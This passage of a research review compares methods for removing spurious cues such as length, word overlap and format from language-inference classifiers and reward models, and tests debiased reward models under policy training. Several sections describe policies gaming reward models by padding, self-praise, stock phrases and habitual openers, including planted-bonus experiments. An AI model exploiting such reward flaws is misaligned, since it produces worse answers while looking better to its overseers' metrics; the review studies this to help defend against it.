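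$$\frac{p_j^{\,1-\beta}}{\sum_k p_k^{\,1-\beta}}$$

If the teacher gives the three labels 90%, 5% and 5%, the target for the top label is 83% when β is 0.2 but only 47% when β is 0.8. The main model still learns which label is right, but doesn't learn to assign it a high probability when word overlap alone would reveal the answer.

Sanh and colleagues trained their bias-only model, a version of BERT with 4 million parameters, on the same data without specifying which biases it should learn. They relied on its small size to make it learn shortcuts. Of its 1,000 most confident mistakes, 46% were wrong predictions of contradiction, nearly all for hypotheses that contained a negation. Another 51% were wrong predictions of entailment, mostly for pairs of sentences that shared many words. The model had learned two biases that earlier researchers had identified by hand.

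The table shows BERT's accuracy before and after each correction. The HANS figures average the two halves.

| Method | Bias specified in advance | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of experts (Clark and colleagues) | Word overlap | 84.2% → 83.0% | 62.4% → 67.9% |
| Reweighting (Clark and colleagues) | Word overlap | 84.2% → 83.5% | 62.4% → 69.2% |
| Confidence regularisation (Utama and colleagues) | Word overlap | 84.3% → 84.3% | 61.1% → 69.1% |
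| Small bias-only model (Sanh and colleagues) | None | 84.5% → 81.4% | 62.4% → 68.8% |
| Small bias-only model plus the ordinary loss (Sanh and colleagues) | None | 84.5% → 83.3% | 62.4% → 67.9% |

The gains on HANS are all between 5 and 8 points, and every corrected model still scores far lower on HANS than on MNLI. Confidence regularisation has the strongest case for improving HANS accuracy without reducing MNLI accuracy. However, training on the teacher's predictions without any information about the bias raised the HANS score to 64.4%, so about 40% of the method's gain did not come from identifying biased examples. The RewardExplainer team found a similar effect when it gave reward models extra ordinary data as a control.

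The averages also obscure opposite changes in accuracy on the two halves of HANS. With Sanh and colleagues' small bias-only model, accuracy rose from 26.7% to 56.4% where the shortcuts fail and fell from 98.1% to 81.1% where they work. Product of experts caused a larger loss in paraphrase detection, where Utama and colleagues trained BERT to recognise questions with the same meaning and tested it on pairs that share most of their words. It raised accuracy on the non-matching pairs from 9.8% to 49.9%, but lowered it on the matching ones from 96.9% to 71.0%. Confidence regularisation gave 19.8% and 91.0%, a smaller gain and a smaller loss. Word overlap alone could solve almost 80% of the training pairs, which left few examples for learning anything else. Adding 2,500 pairs of the kind used in the test helped more, and confidence regularisation worked best in combination with them, reaching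 77.1% overall against 71.6% for ordinary training on the same data.

How much accuracy the main model loses to a correction also depends on what it can learn beyond the shortcut. Experiments by He and colleagues used residual fitting, a product of experts with a frozen bias-only model. When the bias-only model received the words of both sentences but not their order, BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell by only 2.4 points. An older classifier that also ignored word order fell from 72.2% to 56.3%, because it had almost nothing left to learn.

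Sanh and colleagues' small model scored 67% on MNLI, 17 points below BERT, which left plenty that only the main model could learn. There may be less left to learn in reward modeling, where Shen and colleagues' bias-only model was almost as accurate as their reward model. Noisy preference labels may partly explain why the two were so close.

### Weak transfer and noisy results

A correction for one bias often did little for another. Sanh and colleagues' method improved results on HANS but not on the Hard examples of MNLI, where accuracy fell from 77.0% to 76.5%. When they trained on SNLI and tested on seven other sets, product of experts raised accuracy by more than four points on two, barely changed it on two and lowered it on three, including a drop from 55.3% to 49.3% on a diagnostic set covering many linguistic phenomena.

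He and colleagues found the same pattern. Their corrections raised BERT's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on one type of HANS example from 7.8 to between 70.9 and 79.8. On entailed examples where other researchers had added an irrelevant phrase containing a negation, the score rose only from 2.4 to between 4.3 and 17.9. When the added phrase only lowered the word overlap, the score went from 19.2 to between 15.0 and 27.5. Utama and colleagues tested each corrected model only against the bias it targeted, so their results can't show whether correcting for one bias also helped with others.

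Results also varied greatly between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. Over six runs, uncorrected BERT averaged 26.7% on the half of HANS where shortcuts fail, with a standard deviation of 6.2 points. On the examples with reordered words, Sanh and colleagues' combined loss averaged 66.0%, with a standard deviation of 20.2 points. Utama and colleagues ran product of experts five times and got a standard deviation of 2.6 points on HANS as a whole, larger than any difference between the corrected models in the table. Ranking these methods from single runs would therefore be unreliable, and small differences between debiased reward models call for the same caution.

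In Clark and colleagues' most elaborate method, the main model learns how much weight to give the bias-only model on each example, with a penalty to keep that weight from falling to zero. They set the strength of the penalty using the test set because they had no suitable validation data with a different bias, a further weakness that they acknowledged. The patterning experiment on RM-Bench has a similar problem.

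More recent work hasn't settled whether these methods reduce accuracy on ordinary data. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that removing the product of experts lowered accuracy on ordinary SNLI data by 0.2 points, but a difference that small could easily be noise.

### Adversarial removal left the bias recoverable

Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, attached a second classifier to the part of the network that encodes the hypothesis. It tried to predict the label from the hypothesis alone, and gradient reversal trained the encoder to defeat it. A companion paper, *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2019), derives this objective from Bayes' rule. If P is the premise, H the hypothesis and y the label, then

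$$\log p(P\,|\,H,y) = \log p(y\,|\,P,H) + \log p(P\,|\,H) - \log p(y\,|\,H)$$

The middle term doesn't depend on the classifier. Maximising the other terms means predicting the label well from both sentences but badly from the hypothesis alone. DIR's objective for reward models has a similar structure, with a specified bias in place of the hypothesis.

Accuracy on SNLI fell only from 84.2% to 83.6%, and the adversary did badly, as intended. But when Belinkov and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its output, that classifier did almost as well as an ordinary hypothesis-only model, so the clues were still in the encoder's output. Even an encoder with random weights kept enough of them for 63.3% accuracy, perhaps because the pretrained word vectors already contain most of them.

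A second version paired some hypotheses with a random premise and penalised the network for still predicting the original label. It removed more of the bias, but accuracy fell to 78.3% on SNLI and from 68.0% to 55.6% on the Hard examples, where the method should have helped. This is partly because a neutral hypothesis often stays neutral with a random premise, so the network can be penalised for a correct answer. RRM also moves text into unrelated contexts, but it labels two irrelevant responses as a tie, which is a safer assumption.

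### Doubts about counterfactual data

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had people edit a premise or a hypothesis just enough to change the label. When the same hypothesis appears with two premises and two different labels, a model can't determine the label from the hypothesis alone. A hypothesis-only classifier's accuracy on SNLI fell from 69% to 44% when the researchers trained it on the original and edited data together. The next table shows results for full classifiers.

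| Training data | Original test examples | Edited test examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original examples | 72.2% | 49.6% |
| The same, plus 6,600 edited examples | 73.5% | 67.1% |
| 8,300 original examples | 77.8% | 55.4% |
| 500,000 original examples | 90.4% | 64.3% |

Training on 6,600 edited examples helped more on the edited test than training on half a million original ones. But on ordinary examples, training on the augmented set gave results four points lower than training on the same number of original examples. The edited training and test examples came from the same editing process, which may explain part of the gain on the edited test.

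In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested models trained on counterfactually augmented data on examples that weren't produced by the same process. These models did no better than models trained on a similar amount of unaugmented data, and they were sometimes less robust on challenge examples. The researchers concluded that standard crowdsourcing wasn't an effective way to collect counterfactual data.

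Joshi and He offer an explanation for why counterfactual data can fail to help in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021). They treat an edit as a shift in some of a sentence's features. An ideal edit changes the features that determine the label and leaves the spurious ones alone. But several features may determine the label, and an editor making the smallest change will alter only one or two of them. A classifier trained on these edits then relies on the altered features and neglects the others.

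The same thing can happen to a reward model. Suppose accuracy and completeness are both quality features, with an average advantage of 0.04 each and a covariance of 0.5. Ordinary training gives each a weight of 0.053. Now let a tenth of the data be edited pairs in which the winner is one unit more accurate and equally complete. The weight on accuracy rises to 0.30 and the weight on completeness falls to −0.07. Fitting the edited pairs requires a large reward for accuracy. In ordinary pairs, accurate answers also tend to be complete, so the model offsets that reward by penalising completeness. CROME's quality rewrites most closely resemble these edited pairs, so the weight on a quality missing from its list of five could fall in absolute terms, and even become negative.

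### Where the comparison with reward models breaks down

A few researchers now explicitly connect language inference with reward modeling. *When Residualization Helps an Audit* (2026), for example, cites He and colleagues' residual fitting alongside RewardBench and recent work on reward-model bias. But reward-model developers can draw only limited conclusions from work on language inference.

An inference label is usually right or wrong, and the hypothesis alone should not reveal it, so developers can aim to remove that shortcut completely. Complete removal can be the wrong target for preference data, because preferences are a matter of degree and length may be part of what people reasonably want. Preference labels are also noisier. Sanh and colleagues found that the examples their small model got confidently wrong, which have the most influence in a product of experts, lay mostly in a region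 where earlier work had found many labelling mistakes. In preference data, a larger share of the apparent counterexamples will be errors.

A natural language inference classifier only needs to rank the correct label first, so confidence regularisation can lower its confidence without changing its answer. A reward model has less room for this, because the size of the score gap between two responses determines how strongly training pushes a policy towards the higher-scoring one. Softening the targets on every pair where the longer answer won would shrink the reward for quality on those pairs as well as the reward for length.

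The largest difference is that a policy is trained to exploit a reward model's errors, while nothing searches for an inference classifier's errors. HANS is a fixed set of sentences, and in use a classifier encounters misleading word overlap only as often as people write it. Reward hacking can take a shortcut that affects few of the original responses and make it affect most of the policy's later ones. Raising accuracy on HANS from 62% to 69% is a real improvement for a classifier, but a similar improvement in a reward model would still leave many errors for the policy to exploit.

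## What does debiasing cost in accuracy?

Debiasing can lower accuracy because a cue that misleads on some examples still predicts the label on most of them. Product of experts lowered the accuracy of language-inference classifiers on ordinary data by one to three points, and reward models can lose accuracy for the same reason.

Suppose a reward model can judge half of all preference pairs by content, and is right on 90% of those. On the other half, content doesn't help. The longer response wins 60% of pairs in both halves. A model that picks the longer response when content doesn't help scores 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75% on ordinary data. A model that ignores length has to guess on those pairs and scores 70%. The table adds a third model, which has overcorrected and picks the shorter response when content doesn't help.

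| When content doesn't help, the model | Ordinary data | Better response always longer | Same length | Better response always shorter | Average of last three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| picks the longer response | 75% | 95% | 70% | 45% | 70% |
| guesses | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| picks the shorter response | 65% | 45% | 70% | 95% | 70% |

The three models judge content equally well. RM-Bench's overall score would not distinguish them because, much like the last column, it averages the Easy, Normal and Hard splits. A test containing only pairs where the better response is shorter would rank the overcorrected model first, though that model does worst on ordinary data. The same-length column best shows real improvement, because it stays at 70% when the fallback rule changes and rises only if the model gets better at judging content.

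Most reported drops in accuracy on held-out preference pairs are smaller than the five points in this example. ODIN and FiMi-RM each changed accuracy by less than a point. Accuracy fell more when Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs to balance the lengths, but that also left them with less training data.

### Averages that hide an exchange

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* contains a real case similar to the invented one. One of its baselines, locally weighted regression (LWR), estimates how a trained model's scores vary with length and subtracts that part. The table compares LWR with a fixed penalty of 0.001 per character on two open reward models, FsfairX and the 2-billion-parameter GRM. The last two rows show DIR, the method of Li and colleagues.

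| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LWR on FsfairX | 88.4% → 59.6% | 75.7% → 74.1% | 49.8% → 80.1% | 71.3% → 71.3% |
| LWR on GRM | 86.7% → 69.5% | 71.5% → 70.2% | 45.7% → 67.0% | 68.0% → 68.9% |
| Length penalty on FsfairX | 88.4% → 82.4% | 75.7% → 77.1% | 49.8% → 59.6% | 71.3% → 73.0% |
| DIR, strength λ raised from 1 to 10 | 88.9% → 74.9% | 73.6% → 71.3% | 47.9% → 64.4% | 70.1% → 70.2% |
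| Ordinary training → DIR on length and sycophancy, λ = 1 | 89.0% → 88.0% | 72.8% → 75.1% | 39.9% → 46.9% | 67.3% → 70.0% |

LWR switched FsfairX from favouring rich style to favouring plain style but left its average score unchanged. On RewardBench, the same correction raised accuracy from 86.7% to 90.1%. A developer who checked only these two overall scores would have missed the reversal.

Li and colleagues' two benchmarks disagree in the other direction. At λ = 10 DIR had its best overall score on RM-Bench, but accuracy on RewardBench fell so much that they call the setting an over-correction and use λ = 1 elsewhere. (The average of 70.1% in the table comes from the three splits. The paper prints 69.4%, which doesn't match them.)

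DIR, in the last row, has a better trade-off. It lost one point on Easy and gained seven on Hard, and its 2.3-point rise on Normal suggests that the model also judged content better. DynaCF's results had the same pattern, with almost no loss on Easy. Patterning, by contrast, lost 14 points on Easy and gained 14 on Hard.

### Is style always spurious?

In the invented example, longer responses win 60% of the time, and the model that ignores length loses five points of accuracy. If longer responses win because the extra detail helps readers, that model has become worse at judging responses. If they win because hurried annotators favour length, it has only stopped agreeing with the annotators' mistakes. Held-out accuracy doesn't distinguish these cases when the same annotators labelled the test pairs.

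*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes a large set of human-annotated preference data, argues for detailed answers because readers can quickly skip what they don't need on a screen, which is easier than asking a follow-up question. It acknowledges that not all the extra information will be useful. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* notes that users sometimes explicitly ask for a longer answer.

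Bharadwaj and colleagues provide the best evidence on what people prefer when content is roughly equal. In their tests with rewritten answers, people chose the lengthened version only about a third of the time, although they liked lists. In the ordinary datasets that Singhal and colleagues measured, the longer response won more often than not. The readers and questions differ, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but the contrast suggests that people value what longer answers tend to contain and don't much value length itself. On this evidence, a reward model should stop rewarding padding but can reasonably go on rewarding some structure.

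Presentation is hard to separate from content in data that nobody has edited. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses votes from Compar:IA, a French site for comparing language models. It fits one model with only formatting features and a second that adds length and language features, because length may reflect completeness as well as presentation. The paper measures vocabulary variety by the share of distinct words, which tends to fall as a text grows, so it also calculates that share within a moving window of 50 tokens. A correction aimed at length could easily change how the reward model treats vocabulary and completeness too.

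Most corrections act on a feature such as length as a whole, as Lamparth and colleagues point out, without separating its useful part from its spurious part. Separating them would require edited responses, more reliable labels or stronger assumptions about the data.

### Reward models that came to prefer brevity

Fein and colleagues found significant length biases in all five reward models they tested on school maths problems, though not all in the same direction. An older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, could not tell right answers from wrong ones of similar length, but it usually picked the right answer when that answer was padded to more than twice its original length. Several newer models, all trained on carefully curated data, became less accurate when the right answer was wordy.

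Fein and colleagues think that efforts to remove the preference for wordy answers caused the reversal. They didn't test this by retraining a model, and the curation behind the Skywork models in their sample didn't target length.

Explicit penalties overshoot easily. In the work on inference-time intervention, each reward model also picked the best and worst of five responses to a prompt. GRM's best response was longer than its worst in 54.9% of cases, but in only 25.7% after the penalty of 0.001 per character. The same penalty lowered FsfairX's figure from 63.2% to 41.1%. Reward models use different scales, so a penalty that suits one can be far too strong for another.

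Lamparth and colleagues define overcorrection as a fall in the true quality of the policy's responses when the policy hasn't moved towards any other spurious feature. They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish this from a successful correction, even if the researchers know the true quality of every response. The split scores above are therefore only a warning sign for overcorrection, and good scores don't rule it out.

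### Head-to-head comparisons

Few studies train rival methods on the same data from the same starting model. Li and colleagues compared several methods this way, using Llama 3.1 8B. In their sycophancy experiments, accuracy on test pairs without the planted phrase, averaged over nine settings, was 85.4% for ordinary training, 87.7% for InfoRM and 87.9% for DIR. Neither correction reduced average accuracy on these pairs, and the gap between the two is too small to matter.

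Their format experiment, whose false examples favoured bold text and lists, also included Format Decoupling, a rival method that penalises the correlation between score and format. The table averages accuracy over four areas of RewardBench.

| Training method | Preference for bold text | Preference for lists | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| False examples deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 78.4% |
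| Format Decoupling | 50.5% | 53.0% | 85.7% |
| DIR | 51.2% | 52.0% | 88.7% |

All three corrections removed the bias, so the choice between them depends on accuracy. DIR has the best average, although it lost 5.3 points on the easiest of the four areas. Li and colleagues conclude from the second row that deleting biased examples harms what the model learns. But the deleted examples made up only 2% of the data and had false labels, so deleting them shouldn't lower accuracy by six points. If something else about that training run caused the drop, differences between runs could also explain DIR's lead of three to four points.

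Their length comparison on RM-Bench is hard to interpret. ALBM, an earlier method for length bias, scored 90.3% on Easy and 71.5% on Normal, against 88.9% and 73.6% for DIR. The paper gives both methods exactly 47.88% on Hard, and neither method's three scores average to its reported total, so at least one figure is probably wrong. Li and colleagues also chose λ = 1 after comparing seven values on RewardBench, which gives DIR an advantage on that benchmark.

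Comparing results from different papers is even less reliable. The five uncorrected reward models in the *BiasReducer* experiments score between 44.6% and 60.0% on RM-Bench Hard, a spread larger than the gain from most corrections. One of them, GRM Llama 3.2 3B, scores 48.9% in these experiments but 53.0% in another paper that lists a model of the same name and size. Only a method's gain over its own starting point is worth comparing, and even that depends on the model. Further training on RRM-style data added 2.6 points to one of the five models and 5.3 to another.

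Training methods also have to beat corrections to a finished model, which take far less compute. The neuron-level method in the inference-time paper replaces the activations of under 2% of a reward model's neurons with their median values. It changed Easy accuracy by only half a point but did little for Hard accuracy, adding 1.9 points for GRM and subtracting 0.8 for FsfairX. *BiasReducer* edits only the weights of the final layer, and raised average Hard accuracy from 52.5% to 60.8%, compared with 56.8% for fine-tuning on RRM-style data and 54.5% for fine-tuning on counterfactual pairs. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) also edits the final layer, removing the directions that separate score-gaming responses from good ones. Averaged over eight reward models, it raised Hard accuracy from 56.4% to 61.7%, against 57.0% for the better of two fine-tuning baselines, though a single model accounts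 for about half of the total gain. These comparisons probably favor the edits, because the baselines fine-tuned finished models instead of applying a training method from the start, and because both papers' main RM-Bench results cover only the Hard split, where an overcorrected model does best. *BiasReducer* does, however, reject any edit that lowers accuracy on ordinary validation pairs by more than two points. A training method that gains four or five points on Hard therefore needs to show a smaller loss on Easy, or a gain on Normal, to justify its extra compute.

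## Do debiased reward models hold up when a policy is trained against them?

A reward model error that barely changes accuracy on test pairs can affect most of a policy's answers. Suppose 0.1% of the starting model's responses contain a stock phrase, and the reward model wrongly adds 1 point for it. About 0.2% of test pairs include the phrase, so correcting the error could raise test accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. But with the drift penalty β at 0.1, full optimisation multiplies the odds of the phrase by $e^{10}$, so it would appear in 96% of the policy's responses.

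### Watching quality while the score rises

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set out the standard test in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement to label training data for smaller reward models, then optimised policies against the smaller models. As optimisation continued, the policies' scores from the smaller models kept rising, while their scores from the large model rose and then fell.

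Simple curves fitted the large model's score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model, so that d grows as the policy drifts. The gain in quality is then roughly

$$d\,(a - b\log d)\ \text{ for reinforcement learning},\qquad d\,(a - b\,d)\ \text{ for best-of-N}$$

The constant a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how fast the small model's errors reduce the gain. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, quality under reinforcement learning peaks at d = 2.7, with a gain of 1.36. If debiasing cut b to 0.4, the peak would move to d = 4.5 and the gain there would rise to 1.79, but quality would still fall after that. A short training run can therefore miss flaws in a reward model that a longer run would reveal.

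Outside a simulation, no large model defines true quality, so researchers estimate it with human raters, benchmarks with fixed answers or a language-model judge, and look for the point where the estimate starts to fall.

### The developers' own policy runs

Several developers of debiasing methods trained a policy against their corrected reward models. In the table, an epoch is one pass through the training prompts.

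| Method | Policy | Optimisation | Measure of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal reward models | Llama-3 8B | PPO, one epoch for length and two for sycophancy | Win rate against the starting model; how often a planted phrase appears |
| Product of experts | LLaMA 7B, BLOOMZ 7B | PPO | Human raters, GPT-4, the AlpacaFarm evaluator |
| ODIN | Vicuna-7B | PPO | GPT-4 scores at matched length |
| InfoRM | Four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters | PPO, with tests throughout training | GPT-4 |
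| RRM | Gemma-2-9b-it | DPO on responses the reward model ranked | Chat benchmarks with GPT-4 as judge |
| DIR | Two 8-billion-parameter Llama models | PPO, one epoch on 20,000 prompts | Nine benchmarks with fixed answers; Qwen3-235B as judge |
| CROME | Gemma-2-9B-IT | Best of 4 to 32 responses | GPT-4 |

The clearest effect is on length. In experiments by Shen and colleagues, the starting model's answers averaged 513 tokens. PPO training raised the average to 689 with an ordinary reward model and to 586 with the product-of-experts model. Answers kept getting longer throughout training with the ordinary model, but rose slightly and then levelled off with the product-of-experts model.

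Shorter answers aren't necessarily better, so the more informative comparisons hold length fixed. Wang and colleagues, who developed the causal reward models, ran PPO with many different settings and plotted each policy's win rate against the length of its answers. At similar lengths, policies trained with their penalty on mismatched score distributions won more often than policies trained with an ordinary reward model and an explicit length penalty. ODIN also reports better policies at a given length, using the same kind of plot. Because the answers compared are similar in length, a judge's preference for long answers can't explain these differences.

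Benchmarks with fixed answers don't need a judge. Li and colleagues measured average accuracy on nine such benchmarks, covering maths, reading, general knowledge, code and instruction-following. The uncorrected model in the table is Skywork's open reward model.

| Reward model used for PPO | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B, no earlier preference training |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 62.8% | 55.7% |
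| Uncorrected | 63.3% | 56.9% |
| Product of experts | 63.1% | 57.9% |
| InfoRM | 62.8% | 55.3% |
| DIR | 66.2% | 59.3% |

DIR did best with both policies. With the first policy, most of the gain over the starting model came from one trivia test, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 55.9%. Scores on the other eight benchmarks rose by only 0.9 points on average, but they fell by 1.5 points with the uncorrected reward model. These tests show that DIR did no general damage, but they measure few of the things people judge when comparing chat answers. The scores also come from one point in training, so they can't show whether quality would have kept rising.

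DPO puts less pressure on a reward model, because the policy learns from a fixed set of ranked responses and doesn't keep searching for new ones that score well. A policy trained this way on rankings from RRM scored 8.31 out of 10 on MT-Bench, against 7.27 for one trained on rankings from an ordinary reward model. It also won 52.5% of length-adjusted comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 33.5%. Li and colleagues added their debiasing term to DPO itself, which raised the policy's win rate against its starting model from 38.6% to 45.3% for one model and from 44.1% to 49.1% for the other. Both policies still won less than half the time, so the judge slightly preferred the answers from before training.

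Best-of-N is a mild test too. Picking the best of N responses moves the output distribution away from the starting model by a KL divergence of at most ln N − (N−1)/N. That is 2.5 at N = 32, or d = 1.6 in the curves above, and reinforcement learning can go much further. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* reports that, across 2,985 prompts at N = 4, GPT-4 preferred CROME's pick on 28.1% and an ordinary reward model's pick on 13.9%. At N = 32 the figures were 44.8% and 21.9%, and the rest were ties. CROME won about two thirds of the comparisons that weren't ties at every N. On a test of harmful requests, its lead over both the ordinary model and RRM grew with N.

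### Evaluators that may share the bias

GPT-4 or another language model judged most of these comparisons. Such a judge may have the same biases as the reward model and so overrate a policy that has learned to exploit them. Shen and colleagues also used human raters, which provides a check. Their win rates count a tie as half a win.

| Product-of-experts policy compared with | Human raters | AlpacaFarm | GPT-4 |
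|---|---|---|---|
| The response people chose in the dataset | 67.7% | 74.4% | 75.3% |
| The starting model | 54.2% | 59.4% | 56.4% |
| A policy trained on an ordinary reward model | 57.5% | 61.4% | 59.6% |

The raters and the automatic evaluators agreed on the winner in all three comparisons, but the raters saw a smaller advantage each time. The human sample was small, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

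The same study contains a more worrying result. Shen and colleagues also trained a policy on the bias-only model, the small network meant to absorb length bias, and scored every policy with several reward models, including the corrected one and a separate one built on the open model GPT-J.

| Policy | Average length (tokens) | Score from the corrected model | Score from the GPT-J model |
|---|---|---|---|
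| Starting model | 532 | 2.81 | 0.193 |
| Trained on an ordinary reward model | 721 | 3.41 | 0.291 |
| Trained on the corrected model | 617 | 3.43 | 0.289 |
| Trained on the bias-only model | 713 | 3.85 | 0.152 |

Of the four policies, the corrected model gave its highest average score to the one trained against the bias-only model, but the GPT-J model ranked that policy below the starting model. So the corrected model still had a weakness that PPO hadn't found when training against it, though a longer run might have. The GPT-J model has faults too, and the bias-only model had learned some quality as well as length, but the disagreement between the corrected model's scores and the GPT-J model's is large.

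### Limits on the policy as well as the reward model

Miao and colleagues came closest to the test that Gao and colleagues described, because they compared each policy with its starting model at many points during PPO. With an ordinary reward model, GPT-4's preference for the policy's answers fell sharply late in training. With InfoRM, which compresses the reward model's internal representation, this decline disappeared on requests for help but remained on provocative requests, where a good answer avoids harm.

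To deal with the remainder, they also limited how far the policy could move. They noticed that the responses GPT-4 flagged as hacked, for instance for excessive caution or repetition, lay far from the starting model's responses in InfoRM's compressed representation. Their penalty therefore grows with that distance. If s is the representation of a response, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the starting model's representations, the policy trains on

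$$r - \gamma\sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}$$

where γ sets the strength. In one dimension the square root is simply the number of standard deviations from the mean. The usual KL penalty keeps the probability of each token close to the starting model's, whereas this one leaves the policy free to change its wording as long as the representation stays in familiar territory.

The next table shows the first policy's win rate minus its loss rate on provocative requests, with GPT-4 as judge.

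| Comparison | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM against an ordinary reward model | +56.0 | +59.1 | +63.8 | +62.7 |
| InfoRM against an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty | +6.5 | +4.7 | −8.1 | −2.2 |
| InfoRM with the distance penalty against an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty | +26.7 | +25.0 | +6.8 | +23.3 |

InfoRM's improvement in the first row is very large, but the second row shows that a KL penalty on the policy, with no change to the reward model, recovered nearly all of it and did better than InfoRM for two of the four policies. On requests for help, InfoRM still led the KL penalty by 47 to 61 points. A debiased reward model should therefore have to beat an ordinary one used with a well-chosen limit on policy drift, which several of the experiments in the first table don't test.

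Another approach is to train several reward models and combine their scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose three models score a garbled answer 3, 0 and −1. The lowest score is −1, so the policy gains nothing from that answer. If all three score a padded answer about 2, the lowest score is also about 2, so the policy is still rewarded for padding.

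In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that reward models that did equally well on held-out pairs often disagreed about a policy's responses, and that combining them in an ensemble reduced reward hacking. Ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when only their fine-tuning differed. Hacking remained in either case because the members shared some errors, as models trained on the same preference data tend to. In Miao and colleagues' comparisons, policies trained on three kinds of ensemble also did worse than those trained on InfoRM, though usually by a smaller margin than policies trained on a single ordinary model.

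### Which biases does a policy exploit?

A policy won't necessarily find every bias in a reward model. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases to see which ones a policy would use. They are not the team that developed causal reward models. In rubric-based training, a language-model judge scores each response against written criteria. The researchers added a 0.5 bonus to that score whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, and tracked the score without the bonus separately.

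Qwen3-4B was trained with GRPO on either instruction-following or health questions, with a reward bonus for one of four features in each run: particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise, or a fixed output structure. The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. It never took up blessings in instruction-following or the fixed structure in health answers, perhaps because it rarely produced either one there at the start.

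Hacking started between step 68 and step 478. Wang and colleagues relate this timing to how strongly the feature was associated with good answers in the first 60 steps, which they measure with an odds ratio. For example, if 20% of good answers and 10% of bad ones contain the feature, the odds are 0.25 and 0.11, and the ratio is 2.25. The benchmark scores in the table are for IFBench, a test of instruction-following, and HealthBench, a test on health questions.

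| Training task | Planted bonus | Early odds ratio | Hacking begins at step | Benchmark after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| | Fixed structure | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Health | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

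The lower the odds ratio, the later the hacking began. This fits how reinforcement learning works, because a policy learning to give good answers also picks up the features that tend to appear in them, and so soon collects the bonus often. It has to find a feature by chance if good answers rarely have it. There are only three data points per task, but the order was the same when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

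Self-praise took longest to appear but did the most damage in both tasks, leaving the policy below its starting scores of 31.7 and 42.8. How hard a feature was to produce also affected how fast it spread. The structured format spread slowly once the policy had found it, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers whether the bonus was small or large. When asked to write in that format, Qwen3-4B managed it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

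The experiment also shows that an evaluation can miss the damage. The policy trained with the self-praise bonus on instructions scored almost ten points lower on IFBench than the clean run. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, it scored 10.5, above both the starting model (10.3) and the clean run (8.5). Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge favored the habits the policy had picked up.

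A bias measured on fixed responses therefore gives only a rough idea of the risk, since the same bonus can be harmless on one task and harmful on another. The policy was also small, and the planted bonuses were simpler than real biases, which overlap with each other and with quality.

### Retraining on the exploits a policy found

If a policy reveals the reward model's weaknesses, a developer can collect the responses that exploit them, label those responses as worse and retrain the reward model. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. Their policy, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played a counsellor replying to patients. The reward model was a standard Bradley-Terry model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. They measured quality with MindEval, a benchmark in which one language model simulates patients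 and another rates the conversations from 1 to 6.

Over 200 steps of training on the reward model alone, the reward-model score kept rising, while the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. The share of replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. By the end, more than 90% of replies showed at least one of 20 habits the researchers had catalogued, such as asking several questions at once or explaining at length why an exercise works.

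The researchers then built about 15,000 new preference pairs from responses to the same prompts. The chosen response in each pair showed none of the habits and had a score in the top quarter, and the rejected one showed at least one habit. They added these to the roughly 30,000 original pairs and trained a new reward model. Test accuracy rose only slightly, from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they trained a policy against the new model, MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the reward-model score continued to climb.

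Baldo and colleagues report that the exploits in this second run were mostly different from those in the first, but their list of 15 only partly supports this. Some habits are new, such as one-word goodbyes, generic sign-offs and calling a patient's remark "really useful". At least five entries repeat habits from the first list, including stacked questions and restating what the patient just said. The prompt for the language model that compiled both lists named length inflation and stacked questions as typical patterns, which may have made the model more likely to report them again. Still, the list suggests that the new pairs didn't fully remove the old biases or prevent new ones.

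The one-word goodbyes look like overcorrection, which can happen when training pairs have a fixed winner. Most of the original habits made replies longer, so the new pairs may have taught the reward model to favour very short ones.

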